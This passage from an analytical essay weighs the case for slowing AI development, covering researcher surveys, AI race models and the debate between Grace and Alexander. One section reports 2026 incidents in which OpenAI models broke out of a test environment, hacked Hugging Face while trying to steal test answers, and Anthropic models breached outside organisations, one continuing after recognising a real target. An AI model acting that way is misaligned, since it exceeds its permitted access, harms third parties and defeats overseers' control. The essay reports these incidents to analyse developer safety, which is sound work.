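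AI Impacts, the research group behind that survey, repeated it in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group wrote to 19,874 researchers and analysed 1,580 responses. The median for the general question doubled from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose by only about two percentage points, to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small change in opinion can move the median from one round number to the next. Across all three versions of the question combined, 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more.

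O'Donovan and colleagues got very different results in the summer of 2024 when they asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk, and 4% named alignment or control. The most common answer was malicious use, at 11%. Of all respondents, 87% thought AI's benefits equaled or outweighed its risks.

| Survey | Respondents | What they estimated or named | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
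| Grace and colleagues, October 2023 | 2,778 | Probability of extinction or a similar loss of power | Median 5% (10% in one version) |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 | The same | Median 10%, mean 18.3% (general question) |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, June–July 2024 | 4,260 | Greatest single worry about AI | Existential risk 3%, alignment and control 4% |

Each side has criticized the other's method. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking researchers for a probability hides their uncertainty and treats them as if they had special access to the future. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also criticizes how the questions were framed. AI Impacts answers in its *FAQ* that its invitation does not mention risk. It adds that in 2023, people who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median.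 This is good evidence that the sample wasn't filled with worried people, but it can't show that a figure such as 5% reflects careful thought.

AI Impacts puts the response rate for the O'Donovan team's survey at 4%, while the team reports 7.6%. Both figures seem to be right. About 7.6% of those invited started the survey, and about 4% gave the 4,260 responses in the final analysis. AI Impacts' own surveys had response rates of 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024.

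The results are easier to reconcile than the argument between the two teams suggests. A researcher can think there is a 10% chance of catastrophe and still worry most about fraud, which is already happening. But someone with those views may not support sacrificing much to prevent the catastrophe, so the 10% median doesn't show that half the field is ready to join a campaign against AI development.

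There is little more recent evidence on whether researchers want to slow AI development. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 researchers, in which nearly 40% wanted to slow development of the most advanced systems. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) apparently describes the same poll, but reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping development. Even a random sample of 103 people would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way.

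### Concern does not make a company harmless

There is some reason to think researchers can be persuaded. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that experts who know least about the central ideas of AI safety are the least concerned. Explaining those ideas might make them more concerned, but people may also learn about them because they are already worried. *Reshaping the AI Industry*, however, argues that most insiders have heard the warnings and dismissed them, and that repeating the same arguments to knowledgeable people seldom works. The post recommends describing the problem in terms that researchers already respect and treating them as colleagues rather than enemies.

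Many insiders who accept the warning keep working. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more and calls that "ridiculously high", as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. He says he would leave if he did not believe that his work directly reduced the risk. According to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, the nonprofit Palisade Research published interviews with Nanda and eleven other current and former employees of frontier companies. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's odds to a coin toss. Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that members of safety teams are overrepresented, so the interviews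 can't show how common such views are. They do show that someone can sincerely fear extinction and still work at a company that builds frontier models.

It may well be the right job for Nanda. But a company's managers decide what to train and when to release it, under pressure from investors and rivals, so employees' worry or carelessness does not determine whether the company is safe. AI Impacts thinks its sample probably underrepresents researchers at frontier companies, so the survey is least informative about the people whose decisions matter most.

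### If the danger lies with a few companies

Most AI researchers are not an immediate danger, mainly because they cannot assemble the computing power to build a dangerous system. Hostility towards the whole field is therefore a mistake. It would lose the goodwill of a large number of these researchers, many of whom want more safety research. Persuading even 1,600 of them to quit would have gained only five weeks in the example above.

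But this doesn't justify leaving the frontier developers alone. Suppose that five companies each account for a tenth of all progress in AI, and that everyone together still needs ten years to reach a dangerous system. Halting one company would then add about 13 months, and halting all five would add ten years. These figures are invented, and they assume that nobody else hires the idle staff or rents the idle chips, which competitors would certainly try to do. But 13 months is so much longer than five weeks that the delay would still be longer even if competitors made up for much of the lost work.

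In 2008, the premise that individual researchers were harmless counted against constraint, because the danger came from a scattered crowd with nobody in particular to regulate. The same premise now makes constraint easier, because a few companies that spend heavily turn the crowd's ideas into frontier systems. A government has only a handful of organisations to regulate, and it can identify them by the computing power they use, as California's SB 53 does. Whether governments can make such rules work and how far the leading developers are ahead of the rest are separate questions.

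The number of groups able to build a dangerous system may grow. AI is already making some research skills easier to acquire, researchers across the field keep publishing better methods, and open-weight models are only months behind the most capable models. If the computing power needed for a dangerous system falls far enough, many more groups will be able to build one, and rules written for the largest companies won't cover them.

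## Could a capable but careless team win the race?

People who want to constrain developers worry about a team that is good enough to compete and willing to skip precautions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that developers who ignore safety may reach superintelligence first, because AI is faster and easier to build that way. If so, carelessness can make up for some lack of ability. How much depends on how far behind the careless team starts and whether its rivals respond by becoming careless too.

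### A race between similar teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this worry into a model. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and μ. It chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). The team with the highest score wins:

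**score = c − s**

The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Because *s* is a probability, a team can gain at most one point by dropping its precautions. If μ is 1, that point is enough to bring the weakest possible team level with the strongest. If μ is 10, most differences in capability are too large for a team to make up by being careless.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team can do better by changing only its own.

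Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, not even their own. All teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Each extra win replaces a rival's success with its own, which is worth *e* more to the team, but only if the AI works, which happens with probability *s*. The gain is therefore ε*se*/μ. Against this, the team's AI is now more dangerous in the races it would have won anyway, which costs ε/*n*. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal, so *se*/μ = 1/*n*, and

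**s = μ / (e × n)**

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With μ = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and cause a disaster half the time. Five teams choose 0.2, and the risk rises to 80%. If two teams have an enmity of only 0.5, they take every precaution and the risk is zero.

Now suppose that everybody knows every team's capability, and that *e* = 1. The runner-up values a rival's success no more than a disaster, so it is willing to drop every precaution. The leader can then stay ahead only if its safety level is no greater than its lead. A leader that is 0.3 points ahead chooses *s* = 0.3 and causes a disaster 70% of the time. For other values of *e*, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

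In the remaining version, each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams gamble and strong ones take more care, according to *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again with a maximum of 1. The formulas in the paper give these disaster risks:

| Teams | μ | Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
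| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that knowing more about the teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has reason to skimp on safety, as does a leader that sees a rival close behind, but without that knowledge a team has little reason to. Extra teams usually add to the danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high. In that case only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is unlikely to beat several others. For example, with μ = 10 and *e* = 1, the risk is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five.

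In all three versions of the model, the most capable team wins. The model therefore shows a leader giving up precautions because an outsider might overtake it, not a careless outsider overtaking a careful leader. If real races work this way, better alignment methods won't help much unless they take so little time and effort that a leader under pressure would still use them. Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing enmity between teams by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects.

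### A careful team against a careless one

The teams in that model differ in ability but want the same things. The argument for constraint is often about developers that differ in how much they care about safety, which calls for a variation that is not in the paper. Suppose that one of two teams always takes every precaution and the other never takes any. The careless team then wins unless the careful one is more than a point more capable:

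**chance that the careless team wins = 1 − (μ − 1)² / (2μ²)**

This holds when μ is at least 1. The careless team always wins at μ = 1, 7 times in 8 at μ = 2, about 72% of the time at μ = 4, and about 60% of the time at μ = 10. Because it takes no precautions, each of its wins is a disaster. The careful team needs a head start of one point to have an even chance. At μ = 4, it needs a head start of about 3.2 points to win nine times out of ten.

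No company is as reckless as that. In the earlier invented example, the chance of catastrophe was 0.2 with the careful developer's system and 0.6 with the careless one's, so their safety levels are 0.8 and 0.4. If each developer's capability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 2, the careless developer wins 68% of the time and the total risk is 0.47. In the earlier example, it won only 40% of the time and the total risk was 0.36. The careful developer would need a head start of about 0.6 points to get those odds here. Someone who expects the careful developer to win is therefore assuming that it is clearly better, that precautions take little time, or that luck matters a great deal.

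### Luck, laggards and suspicion

Luck is the main addition in Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. In Armstrong's model, the highest score always wins. Here it only makes winning more likely:

**chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))**

The lead is the difference between the two scores, and *m* measures how decisive it is. A team half a point ahead wins 95% of the time when *m* = 6 but only 62% when *m* = 1. Luck makes carelessness less useful. If two teams are equally capable and only one takes precautions, the careless one always wins in Armstrong's model but wins only 73% of the time when *m* = 1. Teams skip fewer precautions when skipping them helps less, so Emery-Xu and colleagues find that races are usually safer when the lead is less decisive.

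They also qualify the earlier result about information. When capabilities are public, two teams may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and drop their precautions. In one example with an enmity of 0.9, public information is safer than private information when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. They illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s, when the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. In 1961 the US government learned that the Soviet Union had 4, while the United States had built 40.

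Nobody has measured *m* for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that it rises as a technology matures and developers become surer of what their effort will achieve. Companies that spend billions on computing power presumably expect it to produce better models, which suggests a fairly high *m*. If so, the gloomier results apply. But how better models would lead to superintelligence is much less certain, and a company that spends billions could still be wrong about it.

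*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models a race that unfolds over time. Two countries gradually learn about a risky technology, and in each period they can use it or wait until they understand it better. In one example, using it at the limit of a country's knowledge carries an 11% risk of disaster at each attempt, compared with 1% a step below that limit. A country hopelessly behind gives up, but one that still has a chance may gamble if it hates losing enough. Once it has caught up, it can achieve the same performance more safely. The paper compares the two countries to runners near the finish. A runner far behind accepts defeat, and two runners side by side may both fear being caught cheating, but one slightly too far back can win only by taking a short cut.

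In Stafford and colleagues' model, a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. They describe the dangerous competitors as "capable but frustrated laggards". In Armstrong's public-information model, by contrast, a smaller lead is always at least as dangerous as a larger one. Greater enmity never makes the race safer in either model. In their draft, Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can sometimes lead racers to take more risk, which is a separate worry about alignment work.

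The number of competitors also matters. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed. Above a certain number of companies, each one races even though it expects that reaching AGI would do it more harm than good.

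Fear of a careless team can keep companies racing even if no such team exists. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can permanently stop developing AI, where each notices only after a delay that the other has stopped. If each thinks it likely enough that the other will never stop, both race until disaster strikes, even when both would be willing to stop if the other did. In January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined it, and he answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed but called an enforceable agreement very hard.

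In their second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh reach a more hopeful conclusion about companies that can pause and restart development. They assume the danger grows as the best AI gets further ahead of safety research. When the danger is small, both companies race. When it is large, the companies can sustain a pattern in which the leader eventually pauses, a lagging rival catches up, and once they are level neither moves too far ahead of safety research. In between, either outcome is possible. Slowing down is harder to sustain if companies can hide their progress until they release a product, because a company that doesn't slow down can build a lead before anyone responds.

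The companies in these models know how large the danger is. A real company that thinks the danger is small may race even if it has no wish to gamble with anyone's life, so behavior that the models would count as careless can come from an honest disagreement about the risk. This matters for efforts to constrain developers, because evidence might persuade a company that is mistaken about the risk, but not one that knows the risk and has already accepted it.

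### How people behaved in a race game

Models rest on the assumption that people follow their incentives. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people actually behave. They recruited 471 people online, 340 of whom completed the experiment. Participants played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more that round. After the fifth round, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so nobody knew how long it would last.

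The player who had gone further received 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the game. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum probability of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

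In the main analysis, which covers 338 people from the second round onwards, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was either 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they were not. People's general taste for gambling, measured in a separate task, also didn't predict their choices, though the researchers had expected it to. The researchers added the 10% version after the first results surprised them.

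The findings about competition come from unplanned analyses. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so, after allowing for the player's own last move and position in the race. The effect was smaller and narrowly missed statistical significance in another analysis, which allowed for differences between pairs. Players seem to copy a careless rival, but part of the pattern may come from pairs in which both players liked taking risks.

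The evidence for the claim in the title, that falling behind makes a team desperate enough to take risks, is weaker than the evidence that one team's carelessness spreads to its rival. When both players had just chosen Safe, players who were behind chose Unsafe more often, but this result was significant in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not in another (*p* = 0.113). When the player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, players who were behind chose Unsafe less often. In a simpler analysis that combined all these situations, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, though that could also be chance.

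The game also differs from an AI race in that a setback hurt only the winner, while an AI catastrophe could kill the loser as well. Because every participant had a rival, the experiment cannot show how much more careful people would have been without one. Researchers have since used the game to test AI systems, and *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that frontier language models play it with more extreme policies than people do. That could matter if companies start to let their models decide how fast to proceed.

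### How long a lead lasts

Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two AI races, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. The size of the lead is uncertain in both. The best measurements compare closed models with open-weight ones, and the Singapore Consensus puts that gap at 3 to 12 months. Chinese companies such as Z.ai publish open-weight models, so these figures are some evidence of China's position. But they measure the gap between the countries only indirectly, because a Chinese company may have better models it hasn't released, and American companies publish open-weight models too.

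American companies also keep some of their best models to themselves, which makes it hard to tell who is ahead. In July 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic were testing unreleased models. A company that seems to lead by two months based on released models could be level with its rival or half a year ahead.

How long a lead of a few months lasts depends on how much faster a careless rival moves. Suppose two companies have equal resources, and the leader spends a fifth of them on precautions while the follower spends nothing. The follower then improves its models 25% faster. It eliminates a three-month lead in a year and a six-month lead in two years, even if it copies nothing. The one-fifth figure is invented and probably too high, given how few people at these companies work mainly on safety. If the leader spends only a twentieth on precautions, a six-month lead lasts almost ten years.

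Resources matter more than carelessness in this calculation. If the follower has half the leader's resources, it falls further behind every month even if it takes no precautions. For now this protects careful developers against most careless ones, since few organisations can pay for a frontier model. It doesn't protect them against a careless company with just as much computing power, or against a rival that copies their methods. Even a leader with more resources would use up a six-month lead by stopping for six months to check a finished model.

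The models also simplify how precautions affect speed. In the formula *c* − *s*, each unit of safety slows a team by the same amount. But learning from human feedback, which is one such precaution, also improved companies' products, so it may not have slowed them at all. Delaying a release, refusing certain requests or testing a model for months more clearly puts a developer at a disadvantage. A developer may lose nothing to a careless rival by taking precautions that please customers. The danger is that it will fall behind by taking precautions that customers dislike or don't notice.

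### What the Hugging Face incident cost, and whom

The incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems is a small example of both kinds of harm. According to Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, OpenAI had switched off the models' safeguards for a cybersecurity test, and the models were trying to steal the test's answers. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that they carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. One of the models was more capable than anything OpenAI had released.

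*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the safeguards on American companies' commercial models hindered Hugging Face's investigation because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai in Beijing, and ran it on its own computers, which also kept the stolen passwords in the records from leaving the company. Willison calls the affair the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is making software harder to defend. OpenAI later let Hugging Face join a programme that gives trusted defenders wider access.

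So the careful companies' precaution led a user to switch, at least for a few days, to a competitor whose model it could run without those restrictions. One case cannot show how often this happens. Some customers probably choose a company because its models are harder to misuse, and others may leave after a security failure. But much of the harm from OpenAI's mistake fell on Hugging Face, which had to rebuild affected machines and replace its passwords. A company has less reason to prevent an accident when much of the harm falls on others, and losing customers won't fully correct that.

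### Can anyone tell who is careful?

Holding back careless developers requires identifying them first. OpenAI might have seemed an obvious candidate in July. Its models broke out of their test environment between 11 and 13 July. The company reportedly did not know until Hugging Face published an account of the attack, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. In September, outside researchers reported that OpenAI agents had also attacked RubyGems, a library of shared software, in May.

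But after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic, which describes itself as a safety company, searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations (Hamit, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). The earliest of these cases dated from April. Two of the organisations had not noticed until Anthropic told them. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found a fourth case, from January, that nobody had discovered until August (The Next Web, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*).

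The incidents had different causes. OpenAI's models found their own way out of an isolated environment, and the company said they had used misaligned strategies to solve difficult tasks. Anthropic's models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error involving an outside testing company had left a connection open. Anthropic therefore called its first three incidents closer to an "operational failure" than a failure of alignment. That distinction is fair, but it doesn't establish how careful the company was. In one case, the model recognised that it was probably attacking a real company and carried on, although in another a model stopped for that reason.

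Government testers had an accident as well. Anthropic mentions in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that the UK's AI Security Institute reported unauthorised actions by a Claude model during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. These incidents all happened during tests of what models can do in a cyberattack, and such tests are a precaution. A company that never ran them would have avoided these accidents but learned less about its models.

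Ranking developers by their published incidents can therefore put them in the wrong order. Suppose that a careful developer has two incidents a year and finds 90% of them, while a careless one has four and finds 30%. If both publish everything they find, the careful developer reports an average of 1.8 a year and the careless one 1.2. Anyone who uses these counts to decide which developer to hold back will choose the careful one. In the earlier example, holding back the wrong developer raised the total risk by as much as the right choice would have lowered it.

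Whether a company noticed an incident itself, and how quickly, is better evidence than the number of incidents. Anthropic did better than OpenAI on this measure in July because it found its own cases, but it looked only after a competitor's accident prompted it to, and it took months to find some of them. Neither company's record fits a model in which each team chooses a safety level and knows what that level is. A company can sincerely intend to be careful, spend heavily on safety, and still run a flawed test environment.

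Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026, accused AI companies of "underinvesting in safety" and warned that one of them could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing (Rai, 2026, *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting*). He wants companies to go beyond voluntary disclosure by reporting near-misses as well as accidents, meeting minimum safety standards and letting independent assessors check whether they do. Two days earlier, OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety requirements, including independent assessments and incident reporting. A company that asks for such rules may want its rivals to take the same precautions it does, as the race models would predict of a developer that wants to be careful but fears being overtaken.

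Anthropic said it planned to work with METR on an independent review of its incidents. To compare developers, METR or a similar organization would need to conduct the same review at OpenAI and other developers, with the same access to their records.

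## Would slowing the careful developers help the careless ones?

If activists ask every AI company to slow down, the companies that worry most about safety are the most likely to agree, and the rest can use the time to overtake them. The blogger Scott Alexander raised this problem in 2022 in *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, and opponents of a slowdown began to cite him as an authority. Grace replied at length that December.

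### Shame works only on companies that feel it

Alexander imagined safety researchers treating AI companies the way environmentalists treat oil companies. They would lobby for burdensome rules and frown at friends who took jobs in capabilities research. In 2022 the companies most open to that kind of pressure were DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which took safety researchers' arguments seriously. If they slowed down, the lead would pass to companies such as Facebook and Salesforce, which he thought cared less about safety. He asked whether people would rather have OpenAI build superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook build it in 2044. The dates were made up, and he acknowledged that a thirty-year delay might change the answer.

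In the earlier invented example, the careless developer's system was three times as dangerous as the careful one's. Handing the lead to the careless developer therefore reduces risk only if the extra time cuts the danger of its system to less than a third of what it was. The danger would have to fall by about 24% a year over four years, or about 3.6% a year over thirty.

National laws raise the same problem, because American rules don't bind Chinese companies. Alexander added a third possibility to his question, that China builds superintelligence in 2048. He thought an agreement with China sounded very hard, but when people who work on AI policy asked him whether it was harder than aligning a superintelligence, he conceded the point.

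He also thought safety researchers had a lot to lose. The companies employed safety teams, paid them well and let them study the newest models. Future safety researchers would have to come from the students and academics then working on AI, who mostly liked it. If the safety community tried to stop their work, they might come to see safety researchers the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. Friendly companies might also agree to stopgaps, such as a common policy on publishing dangerous results, or even help draft regulation that slowed everyone.

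In March 2023, Alexander asked readers of *Open Thread 268* to stop citing him as if he had argued for leaving AI alone. He wrote of a slowdown, "I'm not against it", and explained that he had wanted to get past essays that called for one without any specifics.

### Is it an arms race?

Grace questioned whether a developer that holds back loses to one that doesn't, and used simple games to show that the answer depends on the danger. Two players each have ten units of wealth and choose whether to build a weapon, which costs one unit. A player who builds alone takes everything the other has. In this ordinary arms race, each player does better by building, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither built.

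Now suppose that if anyone builds, there is a probability *p* that everything is destroyed and both players lose their ten units. A player who builds alone gains 9 with probability 1 − *p* and loses 11 with probability *p*, which averages 9 − 20*p*. The other averages follow in the same way:

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Build | 9 − 20*p* | −1 − 10*p* |
| Hold back | 0 | −10 |

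Building is the better choice when *p* is below 0.45 if the rival holds back, and when *p* is below 0.9 if the rival builds. So below 0.45 the game is still an arms race, and above 0.9 neither player should build, whatever the other does. Between those values, each player does best by copying the other. Grace works through the case of *p* = 0.5, where a player gets −1 by building alone, −6 if both build, and −10 by holding back while the other builds.

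In the middle range, a player has to guess what the rival will do. Given the payoffs, building is worthwhile if the chance that the rival builds is greater than (20*p* − 9)/(10*p*). At *p* = 0.5 this threshold is only 20%, so a little distrust is enough to start a race that neither player wants. At *p* = 0.75 it is 80%, so starting a race takes much more distrust.

These payoffs support Grace's conclusion less than they seem to. The median AI researcher puts the chance of extinction or something similar at 5% to 10%. In a 2023 podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, Grace said she had once estimated it at about 19% and might now go higher. All these figures are well below 45%, and below that level racing is always the better choice.

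But extinction in the game is also no worse than losing to a rival. Grace says she made up the numbers, and the one for extinction matters most. If each player loses 100 units from extinction instead of 10, the lower threshold falls from 0.45 to about 0.08. At *p* = 0.19, a player should then hold back unless it thinks the rival is at least 63% likely to build. The upper threshold stays at 0.9 however bad extinction is, because a second builder adds no danger in this game. If it did, as it probably would in reality, the case for holding back would be stronger.

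The game therefore supports Alexander's worry about a rival that thinks the danger is small, or that will build whatever happens, but not about one that would gladly stop if others did. Grace's remedy for the first kind of rival is information. She argues that if AI is likely to kill whoever builds it, people who know this need no treaty to stop them from building it, just as they need none to stop them from eating sand. She guessed that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI companies would produce a decent slowdown, though she said she had little evidence. But one leader who put the danger at 2% would be enough to keep the race going.

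### Holding back against an all-out racer

Grace also made a spreadsheet for the situation Alexander feared, in which the rival puts everything into speed. Each player divides its effort between safety and capabilities, and more effort on capabilities raises its chance of being first. In her example, AI that nobody has made safe has a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival is also a little less wise, so even an aligned AI from the rival has a 5% chance of a poor result. The other player has an even chance of winning if it puts everything into capabilities and no chance if it puts everything into safety. With these numbers, its best strategy is to put everything into safety.

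A simplified version, which counts every bad outcome as a total loss, shows why. It assumes that if the rival wins, its poor judgement adds 5 percentage points to the expected loss, however safe its system is. If both players race, the expected loss is 14% when the player wins and 19% when the rival does, or 16.5% on average. If the player works only on safety, the rival is certain to win. But Grace assumes that half of the player's safety work also makes the rival's system safer, which cuts the loss to 7% + 5% = 12%.

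The result depends on Grace's assumption that half of the safety work carries over to the rival. If none of it did, the loss would be 19%, and the player would have done better to race. In the simplified version, working only on safety beats putting all effort into racing once about 18% of the work carries over. Assuming that the chance of winning falls steadily as effort moves to safety, it beats every mixture of the two only if about 45% carries over, which is just below Grace's 50%.

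Nobody has measured what share of one developer's safety work carries over to a rival. A published training method could carry over almost completely if the rival chose to use it, while three months of testing one particular model would hardly carry over at all. The example also assumes that a rival that spends nothing on safety would adopt much of the careful developer's work. A rival that is racing may well refuse if that work would slow it down.

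Grace's spreadsheet supports alignment research that other developers can use at least as strongly as it supports slowing down. A developer that slowed down and produced nothing useful to its rivals would lose the race without making the winner any safer. Grace calls her models flawed and claims only that it isn't obvious whether to go faster or slower, because plausible changes in the numbers change the answer. That is enough to answer people who think a developer should obviously go faster if a rival is racing.

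### Would advocacy cost safety researchers their friends?

People who worry about losing the AI industry's goodwill sometimes call advocacy for slower AI "defection", the game theorist's word for betraying a partner. Grace objects that AI researchers presumably don't want to destroy the world, and many of them think their field might, so asking for caution serves their interests too. They also have no moral right to endanger everyone else, so the request doesn't violate one. If people fear that companies will retaliate, she thinks they should say so rather than present a practical worry as a moral accusation. The accusation can itself create resentment. If someone describes every evening with friends as cheating on their partner, the partner may start to resent innocent evenings.

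She is right about the word, but a safety team that loses access to a company's models is no better off if the cause has a different name. Her better reply is that the objection applies only to the safety community. Many other people have a stake in what AI companies do and no access to lose. If advocacy would ruin alignment researchers' useful friendships, they can leave it to others, so the objection doesn't show that nobody should campaign.

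In the 2023 interview, a host suggested that safety advocates have a fixed amount of credibility and should save it until the danger is greater. Grace thought credibility worked more like a bet. If advocates get a slowdown and AI still looks dangerous, people will trust them more next time. She expected to win that bet, because people want AI systems whose decisions they can understand and she thought the industry was far from providing them. Advocates could lose the bet if they predicted a disaster by a certain date and nothing happened.

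So far the industry has not treated all talk of a slowdown as an attack. Its employees signed the July 2026 letter asking the US government to help pace AI development. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, *Open Thread 444* noted that a pause, or at least a short break, had become a mainstream idea. One of the two posts it cited came from an OpenAI researcher. But Alexander's warning was about a hostile campaign that shamed people for their work, which is much harsher than employees asking the government for help.

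### What piles up during a pause

Rohin Shah, the alignment researcher who expected mainstream researchers to fix most problems, had two objections to slowing AI even if it were feasible, one of them close to Alexander's. He thought the public might demand limits on companies that say they are building AGI. Those limits would bind the companies with AGI safety teams but miss any company that said it was only building powerful tools.

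His other objection was that a slowdown would create an overhang of unused computing power and ideas. When the slowdown ends, developers can use all of it at once, and capabilities may jump. Safety researchers would then have less time to study each level of capability before the next arrived, and a misaligned system would have more computing power and better algorithms to exploit.

A comment on the forum post *Against "argument from overhang risk"* estimates how much training runs would jump in size after a three-year pause. It assumes three new generations of Nvidia chips, each providing four times as much computing per dollar as the last, for a total factor of 64. Better algorithms contribute another factor of 64 and bigger budgets a factor of 8, which makes the first training run after the pause effectively about 32,000 times as large. That is too high, because Nvidia has recently taken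 about two years over each generation, which would mean a factor of only 8 from hardware in three years. If algorithms also contributed a factor of 8 and the budget factor stayed the same, the total would be 512, which is still an enormous jump.

There is little historical evidence for such jumps. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a search through several hundred graphs for a technology that some outside event had halted and that then jumped back to its old trend. The closest case was the land speed record. It made no significant progress between 1939 and 1963, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. It then rose very fast for two years once somebody put a jet engine in a car, but did not quite return to the trend.

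The researcher suggested that governments seldom lift a ban completely, and that investors and talented people move elsewhere in the meantime. A reader of AI Impacts' blog replied that progress in most technologies depends on research into the technology itself, whereas progress in AI may depend mainly on computing power, which will keep getting cheaper during a pause. If so, the historical cases are a poor guide to AI.

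*Against "argument from overhang risk"* answers that computing power would improve more slowly. If AI companies stopped their largest training runs, they would buy fewer chips, and chip makers would invest less in the next generation. Critics pointed out that people would still want chips for video games and for running existing models. Their point is stronger now that developers also spend heavily on serving customers.

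AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* considers two extremes for what a developer might do after a three-year pause. If it resumed progress at its old rate, everything after the pause would arrive three years late. If it immediately caught up to where it would have been, a dangerous system originally due two years into the pause would be delayed by only one year, and a system due five years after the pause began would not be delayed at all. According to the post, the outcome would probably be somewhere in between.

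How much progress in hardware and algorithms builds up during a pause depends on what the pause covers. If governments restricted research, training and chip production together, little would build up. If they capped only the largest training runs, hardware and algorithms would keep improving almost as before. Smaller companies could also learn what the leaders already know while the cap held the leaders back. More developers would then be near the front when the cap ended, so this kind of pause could help the careless ones. Governments could reduce both problems by tightening the cap as algorithms improved and lifting it in small steps.

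### Who has to slow down?

Alexander's objection is strongest against pressure on companies that are willing to listen, because nothing makes their rivals slow down too, and the leaders are probably only months ahead. Some people therefore want the most careful company to keep its lead and use it to pause just before the dangerous stage. In the 2023 interview, Grace doubted that a company would choose that moment well or stop for long, with so much power within reach. She thought even a six-month pause by everyone might be longer than any pause a company would take voluntarily at that stage, though she added that she might be naive.

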